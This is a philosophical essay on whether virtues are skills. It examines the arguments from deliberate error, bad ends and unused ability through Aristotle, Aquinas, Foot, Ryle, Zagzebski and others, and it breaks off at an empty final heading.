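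### What the just person cannot do

Just people are physically able to steal, although step 6 may seem to imply otherwise. The *Introduction* (2026) to an issue of the journal *Philosophy* on two-way abilities says that on Aristotle's view the virtue of justice "makes it impossible for the just person to do something unjust". But if a just woman's business partner leaves his purse on the table, she can still see it, pick it up and hide it in her coat.

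In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (V.9, 1137a4–26), Aristotle says people think being just is easy because it is up to them whether they act unjustly. He agrees that it is easy to sleep with a neighbour's wife, hit someone or hand over a bribe. Some people infer that a just man is at least as capable of injustice as anyone else, since he could do each of these things, just as a brave man could throw away his shield and run. Aristotle replies that someone who merely does these things is only incidentally acting unjustly or being a coward. To act unjustly is to do them from a certain state of character, which is neither easy nor simply up to us. He compares this to medicine, which consists in using the knife in a certain way, not merely in using it or not using it.

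The woman is able to take the purse, and whether she does is up to her. Aristotle holds that where acting is up to us, not acting is up to us too, and Campbell reads this as the claim that we, and not nature, necessity or chance, are the cause of both. His example is Socrates, who disobeyed an unjust order that he could have obeyed. The woman might even steal once, out of panic over a debt, without being a thief. Aristotle allows for this in V.6, when someone steals from passion and not from choice.

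She cannot, however, be just while choosing to steal as a settled thief does, because someone who chooses that way no longer wishes for what is just. She also cannot steal out of justice. The editors' claim is right if "something unjust" means an act that comes from an unjust character. If it means taking the purse, Aristotle can say only that a just person won't do it as long as her character doesn't change.

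The impossibility of stealing out of justice may seem to have a parallel in medicine. If Grgić is right that a doctor never does harm as a doctor, then nobody poisons out of medicine either. But the poisoner relies on her medical knowledge to choose the drug and the dose, whereas the thief hardly needs her justice for anything. The qualification is necessary because, as Grgić points out, the virtuous person is also the one who can explain why bad acts are bad. A just woman knows which of her partner's expectations are fair and what he trusts her to do, and this would be useful to someone who meant to cheat him. If she used it for that purpose, Aristotle would say she was no longer just. But she would still be using something that just people know, and this knowledge seems no harder to turn to a bad end than a doctor's. (Aristotle himself asks in the *Eudemian Ethics*, VIII.1, whether a person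 could use justice to act unjustly.)

### Whether the theory explains the contrast

Saying that justice is a state, and that states do not produce the contrary results, does little to explain why nobody acts unjustly out of justice. It only restates the contrast in general terms, like explaining why a fire never cools soup by saying that hot things only heat.

Aristotle does better when he considers the role of a person's desires. If what a doctor wants is no part of her skill, she can make mistakes on purpose, work only for the money, poison people or stay at home without being any less skilled. If what a just person wants is part of her justice, the corresponding acts all count against her. This one difference between skill and virtue explains all of these cases, which we might otherwise have to accept one by one.

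Aristotle's argument relies on how he defines a virtue. Suppose we call someone a "healer" only if she has medical skill and a settled wish to use it for her patients' good. Someone who chooses to poison a patient for money is then not a healer, but a healer's ability to set a broken arm is still a skill. A defender of the virtue-as-skill thesis could say that justice likewise combines skill in dealing with people with a settled wish to deal with them fairly. The argument would then show that justice is more than a skill, so the thesis fails as it stands, but much of what we admire in just people may still be skill.

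Grgić would answer that a virtue does not divide up in this way, because it contains no separate knowledge for a desire to use. This is convincing for the friendly greeting, where it would be odd to look for a technique behind the friendliness. It is less convincing for the swindler who sees that a widow is lonely and knows what will comfort her, since he appears to have the knowledge without wishing her well. Aristotle would say that the swindler has only cleverness, the ability to find effective means to any goal, and that a kind person's knowledge is different.

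## The modern argument that virtue is not a skill

Aristotle thought that a willing error is better than an unwilling one in a skill, but worse in a virtue. Philippa Foot, who helped bring the virtues back into English-speaking moral philosophy, started from this idea in her essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978). That same year, James Wallace published a book, also called *Virtues and Vices*, that separates virtues from skills. Gilbert Ryle had been working on the question since 1940, and Linda Zagzebski took it up in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996). All four came to deny that virtue is a skill, but not all for the same reason.

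### Foot and the spelling mistake

Foot holds that virtues belong to the will. To show how this separates them from skills, she imagines someone who misspells a word on purpose, perhaps, according to an online summary of her essay, *Virtues and Vices* (2026), on a blackboard to illustrate a point. Suppose a teacher writes "seperate" because half his class spells it that way. If a visitor wonders whether he can spell, he can remove the doubt by replying, "I did it deliberately". But the same reply is no defense if someone accuses him of treating a pupil unjustly or acting like a coward.

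The teacher's reply that he knew what he was doing works for spelling because the visitor took the mistake as a sign of ignorance, and the teacher has given another explanation for it. Someone who accuses him of injustice is not mainly accusing him of ignorance, so the same reply doesn't answer the charge, and by making it he gives up one of the few excuses he might have had.

Foot finds the other half of Aristotle's comparison, that deliberate errors are worse than involuntary ones in the case of virtue, hard to interpret. It implies that there is such a thing as involuntary vice, and she doubts that it is clear what this would be. A man who hurts a friend through an accident he could not have foreseen is not unkind. A man who constantly hurts his friends because he never notices how they feel probably is unkind, but we suspect that he would notice if he cared more, so his failure does not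 look entirely involuntary.

Foot therefore sets the ranking aside and relies on the narrower claim about excuses. This makes her argument safer than Aristotle's, because someone who thinks that catastrophic carelessness can reveal a worse character than a small deliberate lie can still agree that "I did it deliberately" does not excuse the lie. She concludes that a skill is only a capacity, whereas a virtue has to engage the will.

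The teacher in Foot's example makes an error for a good purpose, so the example doesn't concern bad ends, which she treats as a separate and less straightforward matter. Ray's *A Fact About the Virtues* quotes her remark that hardly anyone except Peter Geach sees any difficulty in the thought that people may sometimes display virtues in bad actions. The blog post *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009) reproduces a passage giving her own view, that a murderer's courage is "not operating as a virtue".

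### Ryle on forgetting right and wrong

Ryle is best known for distinguishing knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, from knowing that something is the case. Dougherty's *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How* (2020) argues that his interest in know-how came partly from the ancient question of whether virtue is a kind of knowledge. In "Conscience and Moral Convictions" (1940), Ryle answered that moral knowledge, which he equated with virtue, is know-how, or skill.

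Ryle had changed his mind by the time he wrote "On Forgetting the Difference between Right and Wrong" (1958). People forget dates and let their Latin get rusty, but he observes that it would be ridiculous to say one had forgotten the difference between right and wrong. *'An Inculcated Caring'* (2022), a chapter on his view of moral knowledge, quotes his explanation that learning the difference includes "an inculcated caring, a habit of taking certain sorts of things seriously". A man with rusty Latin has lost some of his equipment, whereas a man who becomes less conscientious has himself changed. Ryle therefore regards moral knowledge as a third kind of knowledge that can't be reduced to knowing how or knowing that.

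People keep their sense of right and wrong for life, but that alone would not show that having it requires taking anything seriously, since they hardly ever forget how to ride a bicycle either. Ryle's better evidence is that it sounds odd to say someone has forgotten the difference between right and wrong, whereas we know what it would be to forget how to cycle, even if it seldom happens. Part of the oddity may have another source, though. Someone who says he has forgotten something usually minds, and if he minds having lost his sense of right and wrong, he cannot have lost all of it. That might explain why nobody says it of himself, but not why it also sounds odd when we say it of someone else. McGrath (2015), in *Forgetting the difference between right and wrong*, criticises Ryle's solution along with several others and offers a new one.

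Ryle's contrast between equipment and caring is more useful here than the puzzle and does not depend on it. A retired classicist may still love Latin but no longer be able to read it, or he may be bored with it and still read it perfectly. But nobody can stop caring about honesty and remain as honest as before.

Thomas Aquinas drew a similar contrast in the thirteenth century. In *Of The Subject Of Virtue*, part of his *Summa Theologica*, he says that grammar enables a man to speak correctly but does not ensure that he will, whereas justice gives him a ready will to act justly and also makes him do so. Ryle returned to the subject in "Can Virtue Be Taught?" (1972). According to Dougherty, this paper inspired Clea Rees and Jonathan Webber to object that a virtue is a disposition to act well, while a skill is only a capacity to do so.

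### Wallace and Zagzebski on the differences

Wallace gives several reasons for separating virtues from skills. One is that every virtue is valuable and not every skill is, though Zagzebski replies that this shows only that some skills are not virtues. A more interesting reason concerns the kinds of difficulty people face. Someone learning a skill has technical problems that take practice to solve. Someone who finds a wallet full of money knows how to hand it in, and her only difficulty is that she would like to keep it.

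Zagzebski repeats this argument and also claims that skills are inherently difficult and virtues are not. The philosopher Robert Roberts replies that controlling an inclination can also take technique. Stichter reports his example of a person who wants to act lovingly but whose bad habits and emotions get in the way, and who can learn from a psychologist how to manage them. Stichter adds that if inclination were the only difficulty, it would always be easy to know what honesty requires. These replies show that becoming virtuous involves technical problems as well as temptations. But the person in Roberts's example already has a moral motive before seeing the psychologist, and Roberts does not suggest that the psychologist supplies one.

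Wallace's contrast also helps to explain Foot's. Most spelling mistakes come from technical failures, so a teacher who says he misspelled a word deliberately denies the usual cause. Most injustices come from what people want, so a man who says he acted unjustly on purpose confirms the usual cause.

In *Virtues of the Mind*, Zagzebski's list of differences between virtues and skills includes the point about deliberate errors and the fact that a skill is only a capacity. She repeats Aristotle's requirements about motive and settled character. She also adds that every virtue has a contrary vice, while a skill has only its absence, a difference Aristotle did not use against the comparison with skills. A person may lack generosity because she has never learned to give, like a small child, or because she has become a miser, but a poor speller only lacks the ability to spell well.

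Skills have something like a contrary too. A self-taught violinist may have such a settled habit of holding the bow wrongly that her teacher has to break the habit before he can teach her anything, and he would rather have had a complete beginner. Like a vice, her habit was acquired by practice and reliably makes her play badly. But she would be glad to lose it, whereas the miser wants to keep his money. If that is the remaining difference, Zagzebski's point about vice is another consequence of the fact that virtue involves what a person wants.

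Her own conclusion is close to this. In a sentence quoted in Stichter's *Virtues as Skills in Virtue Epistemology*, she writes that "the motivational component of a virtue defines it more than external effectiveness does", and that the reverse is true of skills. She infers that virtues come first psychologically, because someone who wants to help people will go on to acquire the skills for doing it. Stichter answers that motivation comes first with skills too, since nobody puts in years of practice without wanting to succeed. This is a fair reply to her inference about which comes first, but it does not answer her claim about definition, because a surgeon who operates only for money can still be skilled.

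### Three separate arguments

The misuse argument covers three arguments with the same form. Each takes a feature that all skills are supposed to have and no virtue has, and concludes that no virtue is a skill. Foot's is the argument from deliberate error:

1. If someone has a skill, failing on purpose by the standard of that skill does not count against her having it.
2. If someone has a virtue, failing on purpose by the standard of that virtue does count against her having it.
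3. So no virtue is a skill.

The argument from bad ends begins with cases like the poisoning doctor:

1. Every skill is such that its owner can exercise it competently for a bad end.
2. No virtue is such that its owner can exercise it for a bad end.
3. So no virtue is a skill.

Ryle and Aquinas provide the materials for an argument from unused ability:

1. Every skill is an ability that a person may have without any inclination to use it.
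2. Nobody has a virtue without an inclination to act on it when the occasion calls for it.
3. So no virtue is a skill.

Dougherty attributes the objection about deliberate errors to Aristotle, Foot, Ryle and Zagzebski, among others. He cites Wallace, Daniel Putman and Aaron Stalnaker for the objection about bad ends. He cites Rees and Webber for the objection that skills are mere capacities, and says that Zagzebski, Gary Watson and John Hacker-Wright seem to agree.

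A doctor who uses medical skill to poison someone is probably the first example most people would think of, but neither Foot nor Zagzebski appears among those who argue from bad ends. Dougherty cites Zagzebski as arguing that virtues can have bad ends. Zagzebski can consistently hold this and still deny that virtues are skills, because her reasons come from the other two arguments. Aquinas is an older defender of the second premise, that virtues cannot be turned to bad ends. His definition of virtue, which Ray quotes, includes the condition that "no one can make bad use" of it.

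### Whether one argument leads to another

Someone can accept the premise about skills in one of these arguments without accepting those in the others. Imagine a forger who takes such pride in his work that he never lets a smudged banknote leave his shop. His careful workmanship serves a bad end. But if he tired of the business and deliberately started producing smudged notes, that would count against his careful workmanship, and someone with no inclination to take care would not have the trait. A trait can therefore serve bad ends even though deliberate lapses count against it and having it requires the inclination to exercise it.

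The fact that deliberate errors do not count against an ability does not show that people can have the ability without any inclination to use it. In *Intelligent Virtue*, Julia Annas holds that playing the piano and building require a continuing drive to improve. She could still allow that an excellent pianist may hit a wrong note on purpose to amuse a child.

The inference in the other direction is more tempting, but it does not strictly follow. If a surgeon can have her skill without any wish to operate, it would be odd to question that skill because she once did not wish to operate well. But we can say without contradiction that a surgeon keeps her skill if she is idle and loses it if she sabotages an operation. We think something like this about keeping promises. A man who seldom promises anything may be entirely faithful to his word, but a man who deliberately breaks a promise is not.

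Deliberate error and unused ability are harder to separate for virtues than for skills. A teacher who leaves a word off the board has not misspelled it, but a man who ignores a friend in distress has failed by the standard of kindness. If he does so knowingly, he errs deliberately and also leaves an ability unused.

The premises about skills in both of these arguments follow from a single stronger claim, that what a person wants is never part of her skill. Aristotle's argument relied on this claim, and Foot comes close to it when she calls a skill a mere capacity. If people can want any result for a bad purpose, the claim also implies that every skill can serve a bad end. Dougherty similarly traces the objections about deliberate mistakes and firm character to the idea that skill is a mere capacity. But anyone who thinks that some skills include a commitment will reject the stronger claim,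 and may still accept Foot's point about the blackboard.

### The teacher and the coach

A defender of the argument from deliberate error has to explain cases like this one. A kind singing coach knows that his pupil is about to audition for a panel notorious for its rudeness. At the last rehearsal he deliberately interrupts her, sneers at her vowels and makes her start again. When he explains why, she is grateful.

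The coach resembles the teacher at the blackboard. Both deliberately do what they would normally avoid, both do it for their pupils' benefit, and both can clear themselves by saying so. If the coach has been deliberately unkind without being a less kind man, then a deliberate failure can sometimes leave a virtue intact too, and the second premise is false.

But "seperate" is a misspelling whatever the teacher intended, whereas whether the coach's sneers are unkind depends on what he intended. The sneers are harsh, but kindness does not require anyone to be gentle on every occasion, only to care about other people's good and act accordingly. On this view the coach has not failed by the standard of kindness, so he is not a counterexample.

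In *Virtue*, a chapter of his book *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright points out that killing a tiger and jumping into cold water can both be courageous, and that a person could do either without courage. We therefore cannot define courage by listing the results that brave people achieve. He thinks this also distinguishes virtues from skills, because a chess player must be good at chess but there is no art of "couraging" at which a brave man must be good. He is less sure that what he says about courage and temperance also holds for justice. If his view also holds for kindness, we should not expect to find a type of remark that is always a failure of kindness, in the way that "seperate" is always a failure of spelling.

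This defence may seem to make it true by definition that deliberate unkindness counts against kindness, because it uses a person's reasons to help determine whether he has been unkind. We can avoid this difficulty by using a standard that does not mention reasons, such as whether a remark does the pupil any good. Suppose that two other coaches each tell a pupil that she will never sing in public, and both pupils give up singing. The first coach thought the remark would make her try harder. The second wanted her to give up because she was better than his favourite. Both remarks failed by this standard, but only the second coach intended that. We will think the first coach kinder, even though he showed poor skill in handling pupils and the second may have judged his pupil perfectly.

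Suppose instead that the teacher writes "seperate" out of spite, hoping that a pupil he dislikes will copy it into an examination. We would think much worse of him, but not of his ability to spell. Dougherty's version of Foot's argument covers such cases. His archer deliberately misses the target when he ought not to and still keeps his skill, whereas someone who voluntarily lies when she ought not to casts doubt on her virtue. Adding "when one ought not to" to both premises removes the problem of the kind coach, who had good reason to be harsh.

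A case in which two virtues conflict is harder. A kind woman testifies truthfully against her brother, knowing that a lie would keep him out of prison. Unlike the coach, she cannot say that she hurt him for his own good. Perhaps kindness, properly understood, never asks anyone to lie in court. Or perhaps she did act against kindness, for the sake of honesty, and is no less kind for it. If so, some deliberate failures by the standard of a virtue don't count against having it, and only the qualified premise is true. Even so, her excuse is that she had to do it, not simply that she did it deliberately. If she admitted that she had been looking forward to it, we would doubt her kindness, although her testimony would be the same.

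### What the arguments assume about every skill

All three arguments conclude that no virtue is a skill, so each depends on a premise that must hold for every skill. If even one skill lacked the feature in question, virtues might be like that skill. Annas defends the comparison between virtue and skill this way, claiming only that virtue resembles some skills, those that combine a need to learn with a drive to improve.

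The argument from deliberate error depends on the premise that a deliberate failure never counts against a person's skill. Spelling, archery and surgery fit this premise easily, but the techniques of self-control that Roberts classes as skills fit it less well. Suppose a man on a diet takes a third helping of pudding and says, "I could have refused, but I decided not to." This may be a good defence of his self-control if it is his birthday. But people who lack self-control often say the same thing, and it is not clear how many times he could use this defence before we stopped believing he had the skill.

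The argument from bad ends depends on the premise that every skill can serve a bad end. Examples such as medicine, chess and rhetoric do not establish this, because a single skill whose proper end rules out bad uses would refute it.

The argument from unused ability rests on the premise that a person could have any skill with no inclination to use it. Against this, Stichter cites psychologists' estimates that expertise in any field takes about ten years, or 10,000 hours, of practice at things one cannot yet do. Coaches and expert performers also rank the desire to succeed as the most important factor in eventual success. Dougherty replies that what a person needs to acquire a skill need not be part of the skill, and that the best builder in the world may no longer have any drive to improve. Dougherty's reply seems right, since the premise requires only that the ability can outlast the wish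 to use it, as the idle doctor's did.

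## Whether courage and other virtues can serve bad ends

The misuse argument also depends on the premise that nobody can exercise a virtue for a bad end, which Aquinas accepted as part of the definition of virtue. This premise is easier to believe about kindness than about courage, because a murderer may need courage as much as a firefighter does.

### Aquinas on using a virtue badly

In *The Essence of a Virtue* (*Summa Theologiae* I-II, q. 55), Aquinas discusses a definition, customary in his time, of virtue as a good quality of the mind by which a person lives uprightly, "which no one uses badly", and which God produces in us without our doing anything. In an older translation of the same article, *Whether virtue is suitably defined?*, he traces the wording mainly to Augustine's work on free choice.

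The last clause fits only the virtues that Aquinas thinks God gives people directly, not those they acquire by practice. Some scholars have concluded that he quotes the definition only to set it aside, but Miner, in *Infused virtue as virtue simply*, argues that the definition is the key to Aquinas's whole discussion. The dispute matters little here, because Aquinas says that the rest of the definition fits both sorts of virtue.

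Aquinas also explains why the definition needs the words about bad use. Some settled habits, the vices, always lead to bad acts, and the words about living uprightly exclude them. Others lead sometimes to good and sometimes to bad, such as holding opinions, which may be true or false. The words about bad use exclude these. His definition therefore includes something close to Aristotle's contrast between states of character and two-way abilities.

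Aquinas considers the objection that people use badly whatever they are proud of, and many people are proud of their virtue. He replies that a person can misuse a virtue as an object, by hating it or taking pride in it, but cannot misuse it as the source of an act, which would mean that the virtue's own act was bad. A man who has given money away for years may boast about his generosity, but the boasting does not come from that generosity.

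The distinction also helps when one person takes advantage of another's virtue. A beggar who pretends to be ill uses a passer-by's kindness to cheat her into giving. He exploits her kindness much as a burglar exploits a neighbour's habit of going to bed early. The bad end is his, and she has not used her kindness badly.

Aristotle counted skill, or art, among the intellectual virtues. In *The Distinctions Among the Intellectual Virtues* (q. 57), Aquinas considers the objection that art cannot be a virtue, because nobody uses a virtue badly and some craftsmen use their art badly. He answers that a craftsman who makes a bad object works against his art, just as an expert who deceives people speaks against his own knowledge. Aquinas counts art as a virtue only in a limited sense, because a craftsman also needs a good will to use it well, and he says that justice inclines a craftsman to do his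 work reliably.

The first part of this answer fits botched work better than harmful work, because a locksmith who cuts a perfect key for a burglar has done nothing contrary to his art. The second part does apply to him, since his art explains why the key works but not why he gave it to a burglar, which was a matter of his will.

Aquinas then contrasts art with prudence, his word for practical wisdom. Art is right reason about things to be made, and prudence is right reason about things to be done. Like Aristotle, he thinks a carpenter's desires do not affect how good his chair is, and he compares the carpenter to a geometer, whose good or bad temper makes no difference to a proof. But prudence starts from a person's ends, so no one can have it without desiring the right ones. Aquinas uses this difference to explain why Aristotle ranked deliberate mistakes differently in crafts and in practical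 wisdom.

If a good will is what protects a trait from bad use, the question is whether every virtue includes one. Courage mostly concerns fear, and people with terrible aims often manage their fear very well.

### The brave murderer

Immanuel Kant opens his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785, 4:393–394) with the claim that only a good will is good without qualification. He counts courage, resolution and perseverance as qualities of temperament, but says they can become extremely harmful when the will that uses them is not good. He says the same about moderation, self-control and calm reflection, although the ancients praised these unconditionally. He adds that a scoundrel's coolness makes him both far more dangerous and directly more abominable in our eyes.

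Self-control looks like a skill in that it can make a wrongdoer more effective. A nervous poisoner may spill the dose, while a calm one measures it correctly, as a well-trained one does. We may also find the calm poisoner more abominable, but because her calm shows how little the death troubles her. A poisoner who had to fight down her horror to continue would need more self-control, and many people would find her slightly less repellent.

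Kant's scoundrel does not refute Aquinas. Von Wright notes in *Virtue* that Kant mainly uses his word for virtue in the sense that is opposed to vice and has no plural, so Kant would not count the scoundrel's coolness as a virtue. Kant and Aquinas both think such traits need a good will to be reliably good, but Kant is willing to call the trait "courage" without one.

Foot discusses a sordid murder committed in the face of real danger, either for gain or to get rid of an inconvenient person. *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*, a blogger's imaginary debate with her, reproduces several of her remarks about it. She says that the murderer is certainly no coward, and so lacks a defect that another villain might have had. She finds this no paradox, because one defect can cancel another, as in Aquinas's remark that it is better for a blind horse to be slow.

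Foot thinks a single crime is too little evidence that the murderer's courage is not a virtue in him, since the same courage will often help him do innocent or good things for his family and friends. She compares courage to a poison. A substance can be a poison without acting as one on every occasion, and courage can likewise be a virtue without acting as one when a murderer uses it. According to *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers*, she thinks this explains why some of us will speak of the murderer's courage, or say that the murder took courage, but hesitate to call the murder an act of courage.

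Foot's proposal is incompatible with the simple form of the argument from bad ends. If the murderer exercises real courage, and courage is a virtue, then a person can exercise a virtue for a bad end. If we amend the premise to say that no virtue serves a bad end while it is operating as a virtue, the contrast with skills disappears, because someone could equally say that medicine is not operating as medicine when a doctor poisons a patient. This is not a problem for Foot, who does not argue from bad ends.

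Geach, the one philosopher she names as seeing a difficulty here, wanted to keep the premise. In *The Virtues* (1977) he denies that there is any virtue in facing danger for a wicked cause, and he prefers not to call it courage at all. Foot was closer to this view in her earlier work, where, as Voorhoeve summarises it, courage requires constancy in pursuing a good aim.

Socrates, Plato and Aristotle agreed with Geach. Brink (2006), answering a question about whether a terrorist can be courageous, explains that they thought virtues had to be admirable and were ready to correct ordinary opinion about who has them. They held that standing firm in battle was not courage if the cause was unjust. Brink points out that this makes it attractive to think the virtues are inseparable, so that nobody can be brave without being just.

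Geach's view that courage requires a just cause has odd results. Two soldiers on opposite sides may face gunfire with the same steadiness, each believing what his government has told him. On this view, at most one of them is brave, and we would have to study the origins of the war to find out which. The view is easier to defend if it requires only an aim that the soldier can reasonably think good. Both soldiers might then be brave, and a man who murders for gain still would not be.

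The blogger who debates with Foot goes further and calls the murderer a coward, because he obeys his greed instead of his conscience. This stretches the word too far, since a coward fails through fear. A second murderer who drops his knife and runs when a dog barks is a coward, and we need a word for how the first murderer differs from him.

*Uneasy Virtue* (Driver, 2001) describes Aristotle's distinction between full virtue, which requires practical wisdom, and natural virtue, which children and animals can have. Aristotle says that natural virtue without intelligence does harm, like a powerful body that falls heavily because it cannot see. The murderer might have only natural courage, but the comparison suits a reckless child better, since the murderer may have trained himself to stay calm and may see exactly what he is doing.

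### Mastering fear and caring about other people

Von Wright's account of courage does not mention a good cause. He thinks each virtue involves mastering some passion that would otherwise cloud a person's judgement about what is good or bad for someone. A courageous man may feel intense fear, but he has learned not to let it paralyse him or make him run when he shouldn't. Von Wright says that a man who had never felt fear would not, strictly speaking, be brave.

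Burglars can meet these conditions, and von Wright accepts that they display courage, often in ways that harm their neighbours. He calls courage, temperance and industry self-regarding virtues, because they essentially serve the person who has them. Whether a man's courage benefits other people depends on his attitude to them, so its social value is "accidental".

For the other-regarding virtues of consideration, helpfulness and honesty, he requires concern for others as well as mastery. A considerate man has learned to master the selfish impulses that can distort his view of how his actions affect other people, but we would not call him considerate unless he also cared about those people. A man with only this mastery could foresee exactly how badly his party would disturb the family downstairs and hold it anyway.

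Aquinas divides the virtues in nearly the same way. In *Of The Subject Of Virtue* he argues that a person's will needs no special virtue to want that person's own good, but needs one to want the good of God or a neighbour. He therefore places justice and charity in the will. He places courage and temperance in the emotions, in so far as the emotions obey reason.

Aquinas can still deny that the murderer has courage, on the grounds that the murderer's emotions do not obey reason in the right sense. Elsewhere he discusses men with a strong head for drink, and says that a lower power may be excellent of its kind in someone who departs from reason, without being a human virtue. A murderer's steady nerve could be excellent in the same limited way. But to exclude the murderer, Aquinas has to appeal to reason, which lies outside the emotions themselves. He needs no such step for justice, because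 a man who is ready to cheat people lacks the will that justice consists in.

### Being impatient on purpose

Courage, patience and self-control are executive virtues, traits that help a person carry out her aims but do not determine what those aims are. They seem able to serve bad ends. For example, a woman who poisons her husband with tiny doses over a year needs much patience.

In "Will Power and the Virtues" (1984), Robert Roberts argues that executive virtues also resemble skills when people fail on purpose. In a passage that Stichter quotes, Roberts calls patience a "skill virtue". He agrees that an immoral act is no less immoral for being intentional. If compassion requires a man to be patient and he deliberately isn't, he has no moral excuse. But if someone accuses him of lacking patience, Roberts thinks he can reply that he chose not to exercise it.

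A customs officer might shout at an old man for taking too long to find his papers, then later explain that he had not lost his temper and could have waited all morning, but enjoys making travellers jump. We would think much worse of him for this explanation, but we might also accept, as Roberts would, that he has no trouble staying calm.

Stichter rejects Roberts's argument, even though he holds that virtues are skills and so should welcome it. He replies that virtues concern motivation, and that choosing not to exercise patience when morality requires it is a failure to be patient. The officer may have the capacity for patience, but the virtue requires more than that. Stichter supports this by observing that choosing to act cruelly undermines a person's claim to be kind. This is true, but Roberts can accept it because his claim is about patience, not kindness.

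Ordinary speech gives Stichter better support. People say that a difficult employer can be patient when he wants to be, without meaning that he is a patient man. A patient man is patient fairly regularly, including when he would rather shout. Even so, the officer who shouts for fun has a different problem from a colleague who can't help shouting and might benefit from learning to restrain himself.

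Von Wright would give another reason for doubting the excuse. He thinks that anyone who has a self-regarding virtue necessarily practises it. Such a virtue keeps a person's judgement of his own good clear, and von Wright defines that good in terms of what the person wants. On this view, a drinker who deliberately has a fifth glass has either let desire cloud his judgement, and is to that extent intemperate, or has correctly judged that the glass will do him no harm. He cannot be fully temperate and fail to exercise his temperance. This argument depends on a close connection between what people want and what is good for them, which many philosophers would not accept.

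If Stichter is right, the two arguments give different results for patience. A person who often chooses to be impatient is not patient, so deliberate failure counts against having the virtue. But the woman with the tiny doses may never be impatient, and she still uses her patience to kill.

### Virtues that usually do good

Driver's theory allows for virtues that sometimes do harm. She suggests understanding a virtue as a disposition to act in ways conducive to the good, and she rejects Aristotle's requirement that a virtuous person must see her situation correctly and choose with practical wisdom. Because a virtue is a disposition, lucky accidents don't qualify, and an occasional failure need not count against the trait. Someone without practical wisdom may not know what to do in an unusual situation, but Driver thinks she can still have the virtue, just as a fishing rod is still resilient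 even though it would break under a steamroller.

The fishing rod is a good comparison for kindness that goes wrong. Ray mentions a teacher who gives in to a plea and awards a student credit he has not earned. On Driver's view, the teacher may be showing real kindness, of a sort that usually does good but did not this time. The case shows that a virtue can have bad effects, but because the teacher is not trying to harm anyone, it leaves open whether a virtue can serve a bad end.

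The murderer's courage works perfectly rather than breaking down in unusual conditions, so it is more like a fishing rod that someone uses to whip a dog. On Driver's definition, the trait can still be a virtue if it generally leads to good, which is close to Foot's reason for saying that one crime does not settle the matter. Whether a trait generally leads to good is a question of fact. If most people who could master their fear used the ability to rob banks, courage would not be a virtue on this view. Even if courage is a virtue, the definition does not guarantee that people will never turn it to bad ends.

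Driver's theory also separates virtue from skill for a reason unrelated to misuse. She imagines a nasty, insensitive man who becomes sweet and gentle after a blow to the head, and she counts his new traits as virtues. These traits are not skills, because skills are learned.

### One deliberate lapse

Suppose a woman who has been kind to her sister for forty years loses patience one evening and says the cruellest thing she can think of, meaning to hurt her. Unlike Foot's teacher, she cannot excuse herself by saying that she did it deliberately, but it would be strange to conclude that she had never been kind.

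The conclusion might seem to follow if a virtue has to be, in the translation of Aristotle that Driver quotes, a "firm and unchangeable" characteristic, since a trait that gave way once was evidently not unchangeable. But very few people would have any virtues by this standard. Stichter takes the more usual view that people have virtues to different degrees. He describes a person who occasionally chooses to be cruel as less kind, and a half-hearted attempt at kindness as a sign that someone is not fully virtuous. Aquinas's answer depends on where the virtue came from. Later in the *Summa* (I-II, q. 71, a. 4) he says that a single act of sin does not destroy a virtue acquired by practice, but that one mortal sin destroys the virtues infused by God, because it is contrary to the charity on which they depend.

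A lapse may lower our estimate of a person because it is evidence that she was never as kind as we thought, or because it is a step toward becoming less kind. In either case, it matters what she wanted and how she feels about it now. If the sister's tears horrify her, we will probably say that the remark was unlike her, which implies that her character hasn't changed. If she had been planning the remark since Christmas, we would have to revise our opinion of the forty years.

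The argument from deliberate error requires only that a single lapse count to some extent against a person's having a virtue, not that it disprove it. Even frequent deliberate lapses need not count against a skill. A chess master who threw a game every week but studied hard every night would still be a chess master, whereas a woman who was deliberately cruel every week would not still be kind, however thoughtful she was the rest of the time.

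### By definition or as a discovery

Ray calls Aquinas's claim the no-bad-use thesis and asks what could make it true. We could make it true by definition, calling an action virtuous only when it is the wisest one available, but Ray doubts that the resulting concept would be useful or name anything real. If the only reason for denying that the indulgent teacher shows kindness is that he acted wrongly, the thesis rests on an arbitrary decision about words. Ray hopes to base it instead on a fact about human action, that people's actions are intelligible only because they aim at some good. He thinks we imagine virtues serving unworthy ends largely because we consider actions apart from the goods they aim at.

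This helps with the teacher, who aims to relieve a student's distress. It helps less with the murderer, because money is also a good and an intelligible action can still be murder.

We can also approach Ray's question by asking what a criminal would need to acquire in order to reform. Suppose a bank robber gives up crime and joins the fire brigade. He will have to learn about ladders and smoke and start caring about strangers, but nobody will have to teach him to stay calm in danger. He already has that trait, and it seems to be the same one he used in the banks. If the swindler who robbed the lonely widow reformed, he could likewise keep his talent for reading people, but he has no kindness to carry over. We could follow Geach and withhold the word "courage" until the robber changes his aims, but this would not alter what he has to learn.

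For courage and the other executive virtues, the no-bad-use thesis is true only if we define them so that it is. For kindness, the thesis rests on more than a definition. A kind person by definition cares about other people's good, but we have the word because some people do care in this way, and nobody can use caring about someone as a means of hurting her. A kind man may still do wrong to help a person he cares about, for example by stealing medicine for a sick neighbour. Aquinas would have to say that the theft did not come from his kindness. If we think it did, we can claim at most that nobody uses kindness in order to do harm.

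Justice is harder to misuse because it concerns everyone an action affects. In the first book of the *Republic*, Socrates remarks that a gang of robbers would achieve nothing if its members cheated one another. A robber who always divides the takings fairly is useful to the gang, so his fairness serves a bad end, but he is fair only to his partners. If he were fair to everyone, including the victims, he could not take part in the robbery.

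Whether honesty can serve bad ends is less clear than von Wright's classification suggests. Some people never lie and enjoy telling their friends every unkind thing that others have said about them. Such a person is not honest if she would lie whenever a lie would hurt more. Otherwise, she seems to be both honest and malicious, and her friends may believe her more readily because they know she never lies.

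## Whether a skill has a good end of its own

Nobody uses kindness to do harm, because caring about people is part of being kind. This shows that kindness is not a skill only if every skill can be used to do harm. Medicine may be an exception. Doctors have used it to murder people, but its purpose is to make people healthy, so we might doubt whether a doctor who poisons a patient is practising it competently at all.

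Annas thinks that a doctor who uses her skill to commit murder misdirects the skill itself away from its proper end, which is more than switching it from a good end to a bad one. A tool, by contrast, can be put to another use without being misdirected, as when a man opens a letter with a bread knife.

Her reply might show only that skills have proper ends, or that the proper ends of some skills are good. It might also show that anyone who uses a skill against its proper end is less skilled for doing so. It refutes the misuse argument only if the poisoner either lacks some competence or is not practicing medicine.

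### How people learn to be vicious

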